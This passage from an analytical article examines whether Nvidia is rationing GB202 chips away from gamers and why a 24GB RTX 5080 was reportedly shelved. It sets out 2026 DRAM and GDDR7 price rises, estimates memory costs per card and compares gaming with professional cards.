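| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

Gaming revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, the last separate figure for the same time of year, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. The other businesses now in Edge Computing brought in about $1.5 billion that quarter. If they have not shrunk since, gaming revenue was at most $6.7 billion in the latest quarter, or under 6% of Nvidia's total revenue. It was probably lower, because demand for workstations was strong.

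The new Edge Computing segment includes both gaming and workstation cards, so its revenue cannot be used to tell whether Nvidia is moving GB202 chips from the RTX 5090 to workstation cards, as the leakers described. The segment grew 42% in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Nvidia's filing. That growth could have come from higher sales of gaming cards, higher prices or a shift to professional cards.

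Nvidia's executives have mostly discussed supply in relation to data centres. According to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors in November that Nvidia's supply agreements ran through the end of the decade. The secwatch.observer summary lists supply commitments of $390 billion, up from $279 billion. Data centres bring in about 93% of sales, according to Blackwood (2026) in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, so most of that supply is presumably for them.

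In its statement for the April quarter, Nvidia attributed slower consumer PC sales to weaker demand caused by high memory and system prices, and did not mention a shortage of GPUs. That explanation may hold for the PC market as a whole but not for the RTX 5090, which was selling for twice its launch price.

### Whether Nvidia has moved chips away from gamers

Even if the argument's premises are true, they show only that Nvidia has a motive to ration the chip. The best direct evidence is the report that a board partner could no longer order GB202s. Newegg had 21 RTX 5090 models on sale in November, which is evidence against a complete halt in supply, though partners may have built those cards from chips they already had.

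A smaller supply for gamers, the likelier change, would count as rationing if Nvidia kept its own price well below what gamers were paying and gave professional cards a growing share of the chips. The gaming margin somewhat supports the claim about price. Nvidia hasn't published how many GB202s go to each product line, so the claim about shares depends on what the partner and the leakers have said.

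Nvidia also has little to gain by cutting gamers off completely. Moving 100,000 chips a quarter from $1,999 gaming cards to $8,500 professional ones would add at most $650 million in sales, about 0.6% of its latest quarterly revenue. Keeping 10,000 of those chips for the RTX 5090 would mean giving up about $65 million in sales, a small amount for Nvidia to lose in order to stay at the top of the gaming market.

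## Whether scarce memory explains the card and its reported cancellation

According to the November rumour, Nvidia dropped the 24GB RTX 5080 because of the price of memory, which other companies make. That is plausible, since memory prices had been rising steeply for about a year. But the shortage also makes the October rumour stranger, because leakers were then describing a gaming card with 50% more memory than the existing RTX 5080.

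### How AI demand reaches a gaming card

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the fast working memory in almost every computer. Types of DRAM include GDDR7; DDR5, the main memory in PCs and servers; and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside the GPU in a data centre AI accelerator. All three use the same factory capacity, so in the short run a company has to make less of one to make more of another.

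TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* put the manufacturing cost of HBM at roughly three times that of conventional DRAM, although the two sold for nearly the same price. At those prices a maker would earn more from ordinary server memory, even though AI accelerators are supposed to outbid everyone else. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding*, which relays analysis from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, gives part of the reason. Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 HBM supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and early prices were well below those of 2025. A few months later the big cloud companies began stocking up on DDR5 for AI servers, and its price rose sharply.

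AI therefore uses factory capacity for both the HBM beside the accelerators and the DDR5 in the servers around them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 wafers go to those two uses and 20 to everything else, including GDDR7. If output grows to 110 wafers and AI and server customers take 95, only 15 are left for everything else, a quarter fewer than before even though total output has grown.

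TrendForce described this tight supply of graphics memory all year. For the second quarter of 2026, it forecast that prices would rise because makers gave GDDR limited capacity (reported in I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*). In October, it forecast that GDDR7 output would stay limited because advanced production lines were going to server memory (reported by 蘇, 2026, in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

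The popular idea that AI workstation cards were taking gamers' GDDR7 is more doubtful, at least until the summer. In July, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that the RTX PRO 6000 had not brought the expected wave of GDDR7 demand, and that weak laptop sales had reduced demand further. Prices rose anyway, because makers had moved capacity to other products. By October, however, TrendForce saw AI chips as the main source of GDDR7 demand, according to 蘇.

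### Price rises in 2026

Memory makers sell most of their output at contract prices negotiated with large buyers, usually every quarter. The table gives TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM. Evertiq (2026) reported the rise for the last quarter of 2025. The other figures are forecasts from TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026), TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, DRAMeXchange and 蘇. The last column uses the midpoint of each range, except for the second quarter of 2026, where it uses the full 63%.

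| Quarter | Change on previous quarter | Price level, third quarter of 2025 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 148 |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 232 |
| Q2 2026 | Up to 63% | 379 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 437 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 492 |

If the forecasts were about right, prices rose almost fivefold in five quarters, and they may have risen even more. According to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), TrendForce cited other reports of rises of about 80%, 40% and 20% in the last three of those quarters. Sales figures also suggest steep price rises. Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* notes that memory shipments grew only modestly that quarter, so most of the increase came from prices. Revenue rose another 24.5% the next quarter, to over $192.6 billion, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Together, the two increases almost doubled the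 industry's quarterly revenue in six months.

Cloud companies kept buying at these prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage chips would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecast that their total capital spending would grow by 50% in 2027, so their memory bill would more than double. Several of these companies have multi-year agreements that limit price rises, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). A board partner is a far smaller customer and probably can't get such terms.

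None of these figures is a price for GDDR7. DRAMeXchange reported only that graphics memory was rising along with the rest of the market.

### The cost of eight 3GB chips

The argument behind the reported cancellation depends on how much more 3GB memory chips cost than 2GB ones. Both versions of the RTX 5080 would use eight chips, so if a 3GB chip costs three times as much as a 2GB chip, the memory for the 24GB version would cost three times as much as the memory for the 16GB version. The 24GB card would have 50% more memory, and each gigabyte would cost twice as much.

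A 2GB chip reportedly cost about $20 and a 3GB chip $60–70. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly on hold* put the cost of the RTX 5080's current memory at $120, but its eight 2GB chips would cost about $160 at $20 each. The table shows how much the price of the 3GB chip matters.

| Price of a 3GB chip | Multiple of the 2GB price | Memory for a 24GB card | Extra cost over 16GB |
|---|---|---|---|
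| $30 | 1.5 | $240 | $80 |
| $40 | 2 | $320 | $160 |
| $60 | 3 | $480 | $320 |
| $70 | 3.5 | $560 | $400 |

The first row is what the upgrade would cost if both chips had the same price per gigabyte. A 3GB chip stores 50% more data, so it should need roughly 50% more silicon on the same production process. Most of the reported premium must therefore come from scarcity, and it could shrink quickly if makers produced more 3GB chips.

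### Where the threefold figure comes from

The figure comes from the hardware news site VideoCardz, which got the prices from unnamed sources in July 2026. Club386 carried them on 17 July. TechSpot, Morales's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (2026) and TrendForce's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super Refresh Faces Launch Uncertainty* (2026) followed within three days. They all depend on VideoCardz, so they count as one report. TrendForce surveys memory prices, but its article isn't independent confirmation, because it credits VideoCardz's sources for the prices and the firm's news desk works separately from its researchers.

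The reported ratio also became less precise as it spread. The headline of Morales's article puts 3GB chips at triple the price, while the summary puts them at "twice to thrice". Club386 wrote "up to 3x", although the prices it quoted give a ratio of 3 to 3.5. On 12 November, PC Format's *NVIDIA RTX 5080 z 24 GB pamięci prawdopodobnie nie ujrzy światła dziennego* (2026), based on VideoCardz, again gave a ratio of about three. That could be a new price check or the July figure repeated.

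This was hard to check because the price service DRAMeXchange did not list GDDR7 when Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Rumored To Be Delayed* covered the shortage in November 2025. The prices of 2GB and 3GB chips may also not be comparable, because a partner could be paying an older contract price for the 2GB chips and the current market price for the 3GB ones.

The reported price of 3GB GDDR7, $20–23 a gigabyte, is just below the 2027 price range given for HBM4, a recent generation of HBM. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) puts that range at $3 to $5.50 a gigabit, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte. The GDDR7 price would be very high for graphics memory, but a maker that can sell HBM4 at those prices has little reason to sell scarce GDDR7 cheaply. A large premium for 3GB chips is therefore believable, but the exact multiple of three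 comes from one site's unnamed sources.

### What it would add to the card's price

If everyone in the supply chain passed on only the extra cost of the chips, a 24GB version of a $2,000 RTX 5080 would cost $2,320–2,400. That is a little more than the $2,230 estimated from the price gap between the two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti.

Sellers may raise a card's price by more than the extra memory costs. The 16GB RTX 5060 Ti has four more 2GB chips than the 8GB version. Together those chips cost about $80 at the July price, but the 16GB card cost $230 more in August. With the same markup, a 24GB RTX 5080 would cost roughly $2,900–3,150.

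The upgrade looks least profitable at the prices rumoured before the shortage. Tom's Guide listed the RTX 5080 Super at $999–1,199, at most $200 above the 16GB card's launch price. The larger memory chips alone would now add $320–400 to the cost of each card. TechSpot pointed out that if Nvidia held partners to a price near the official one, they would probably make no cards rather than lose money on each.

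That argument depends on partners paying for the memory. According to TechSpot and TrendForce, Nvidia used to supply memory with its GPUs but began leaving partners to buy their own in 2025. The October report of a single order for GB202 and its memory suggests that Nvidia still supplied the two together, so the arrangement may vary between cards, or Nvidia may have changed it again.

The 24GB card might still have sold despite its high costs, because shops were already charging about $1,000 more than the launch price for the 16GB version. But a seller would have to compare it with the 16GB card, which uses the same GB203 chip. A 16GB card sold at $2,000 leaves $1,840 after paying for the memory. A 24GB card has to sell for at least $2,320 to leave as much, and the seller also has to find eight scarce memory chips. Because the 16GB card was already in short supply, a better version would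 not have brought in many more sales.

Nvidia also faced little pressure from rivals. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER Series 'delayed indefinitely' as NVIDIA informs its partners* relays an earlier Board Channels post that gave the lack of new AMD cards in 2026 as one reason for shelving the Super range, along with memory costs and AI demand for GPUs.

### The same chips on professional cards

The RTX PRO 6000 also uses 3GB memory chips, and its 32 chips would be enough for four 24GB RTX 5080s. In November 2025 Wccftech relayed a rumour that Nvidia might save its scarce 3GB chips for products with higher margins, such as the RTX PRO 6000 and the laptop RTX 5090. The laptop card competes especially closely with the 24GB RTX 5080 for parts, because both combine a GB203 with eight 3GB chips.

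| Card | 3GB chips | Price | Sales value per memory chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000, 2025 dealer price | 32 | $8,500 | $266 |
| 24GB RTX 5080, highest price in Tom's Guide | 8 | $1,199 | $150 |
| 24GB RTX 5080, late 2026 estimate | 8 | $2,400 | $300 |

At the prices expected in 2025, the RTX PRO 6000 brought in nearly twice as much per memory chip as the 24GB RTX 5080 would have. At late 2026 street prices, the RTX 5080 would have been slightly ahead unless the RTX PRO 6000 had risen above $9,600, which it may well have done. The professional card is still the better use of TSMC's wafers, because four RTX 5080s use the same amount of memory as one RTX PRO 6000 but need four GPUs, with about twice the total chip area of its single GB202. Nvidia also probably keeps a larger share of the price of a professional card than of a marked-up gaming card.

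High memory prices also weaken the case for moving GB202 chips from the RTX 5090 to the RTX PRO 6000. At $60–70 a chip, the memory on the professional card costs $1,920–2,240, which is $1,600–1,920 more than the $320 for the sixteen 2GB chips on an RTX 5090. If the professional card still cost $8,500 in November, it sold for only about $1,900 more than the cheapest RTX 5090 at Newegg, so the extra memory would have used up most or all of that gap.

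### Why Nvidia would add memory during a shortage

Earlier reports described Nvidia doing the opposite. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts 16GB RTX 5060 Ti And 5070 Ti Shipments* reported that Nvidia was favouring 8GB cards so that it could ship as many cards as possible. HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%* described a related approach, in which Nvidia prioritised the most expensive card at each memory size. Among the 16GB models, that was the RTX 5080.

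Both approaches make sense if memory is the main limit on production. At November prices, the 16GB RTX 5080 brought in $125 per gigabyte of memory and the RTX 5090 brought in $206, while a 24GB RTX 5080 at $2,400 would bring in $100. A company trying to earn the most from scarce memory would have kept the two existing cards, but according to the factory notice, Nvidia was dropping both for the 24GB model.

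Silva suggested that the card would compensate gamers for losing the RTX 5090. If so, it should have appeared as the RTX 5090 left the range, and Nvidia should have lost interest in it if the RTX 5090 stayed. This explanation fits China better than other markets, because Fisher denied that the RTX 5090 was ending outside China, and rumours of the 24GB card continued for weeks afterwards. The forum post quoted by PC Format described the card as a planned flagship for the Chinese market, where Nvidia was reportedly phasing out the RTX 5090 D V2. The D V2 also has 24GB, so Chinese buyers would have kept the same capacity on a slower card. But the D V2's twelve 2GB chips cost about $240, half as much as the eight 3GB chips in the new card, so Nvidia would have saved GB202 processors but spent much more on memory. If the November report is right, Nvidia may have decided that the processors saved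 did not justify the extra memory cost.

Nvidia may also have planned the larger memory mainly to justify a higher price. That would fit the October reports that it was withdrawing the 16GB version, which would have left buyers without a cheaper alternative. But the RTX 5080 had already doubled in price without any new memory. The reported cancellation also counts against this explanation, because expensive memory would have given Nvidia an excuse to raise prices. The explanation could still be right if Nvidia found that buyers would not pay enough extra to cover the cost of the chips.

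A false leak would explain the missing design materials and test kits that Lilly reported on 2 November. The main evidence that the card was not made up is the July report that a partner already had one of the Super cards, but that report also came from VideoCardz's unnamed sources. Someone may have mistaken an old plan for a new one, in which case the plan for the card would be real but the October notice would be wrong about the timing.

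The best explanation is that Nvidia planned the card before memory prices rose. HotHardware's *Did NVIDIA Cancel Its GeForce RTX 50 Super Refresh?* already listed eight 3GB chips in the rumoured specifications of an RTX 5080 Super, and rumours of that card began months before prices rose steeply in late 2025. The upgrade would have been cheap then. If GDDR7 followed the average price of DRAM, a 2GB chip cost about $5 in the summer of 2025. Even if it cost twice that, and 3GB chips cost the same per gigabyte, replacing eight 2GB chips with 3GB ones would have added only $40 to the cost of a card.

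If the card was an old plan, Nvidia should have run into the same problem each time it returned to it, and the reports fit that pattern. In November 2025, a leaker quoted in TechRadar's *Black Friday could be the right time to buy* claimed that a shortage of 3GB chips had cancelled the Super range. In the reports of July and November 2026, the reason was the price of the same chips. An old plan doesn't explain why Nvidia would have been speeding up the launch in late October, as Lilly reported, while memory was still getting more expensive. Nvidia may have hoped that prices would soon ease, or Lilly's report may have been wrong.

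By November there was little reason to wait for cheaper memory. According to EconoTimes, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, which would leave DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. SK Hynix predicted in July that 2027 would be the industry's worst year for supply. The premium for 3GB chips could still fall while other memory stayed expensive, especially if Micron added to the supply from Samsung and SK Hynix. If a 3GB chip cost one and a half times as much as a 2GB chip, the upgrade would cost about $80 at July's prices, and Nvidia would have much less reason to leave the card out of its range.
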